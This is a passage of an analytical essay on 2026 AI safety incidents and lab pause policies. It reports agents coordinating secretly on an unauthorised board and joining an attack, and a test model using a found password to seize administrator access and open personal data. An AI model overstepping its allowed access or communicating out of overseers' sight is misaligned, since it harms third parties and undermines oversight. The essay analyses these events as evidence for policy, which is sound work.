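The incidents of 2026 come closest to evidence on outcomes. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed it only after the attack.

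Anthropic reported in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left internet access on, contrary to instructions. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more passwords, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight or worked together. The incidents probably include the three break-ins Anthropic announced in July, although Hindustan Times describes them as previously undisclosed.

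The published accounts do not establish whether the weaker promise contributed to these failures. Anthropic changed its policy in February, and its incidents date back only to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. But models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also got out of their test environments in 2026, and Anthropic's policy did not bind those companies. The old promise also may not have applied. It required a pause when Anthropic lacked the safeguards for a model's level of danger, whereas here the company believed the tests were isolated and a contractor had made a mistake. The promise would have helped only if it had led somebody to check the connection first. It might have done so, because a company that must prove its safeguards are ready has more reason to inspect them.

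The incidents are also weak evidence about whether the measures that followed worked. OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run, so the August pause had not fixed every weakness in its controls. OpenAI did respond quickly, which may mean that its monitoring had improved. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments after its own failures. If it runs half as many dangerous tests, it should expect half as many escapes even if its controls are no better. Its pretraining delay is meant to prevent theft and improve alignment, so a few months without test incidents would be weak evidence that the delay worked.

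Total harm also depends on what competitors do during a pause. Some of the risk moves to their models if they use the time to pull ahead with weaker safeguards, but the benefit spreads if they follow the example. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. On the day of Amodei's essay, it also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

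Some researchers think delays on this scale are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely.

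January will test Anthropic's resolve more than November did, because by then the company will have given up six weeks and a rival may have released a better model. If its security work is unfinished and it waits anyway, that will be stronger evidence that a voluntary pause can withstand competition than any policy document is.
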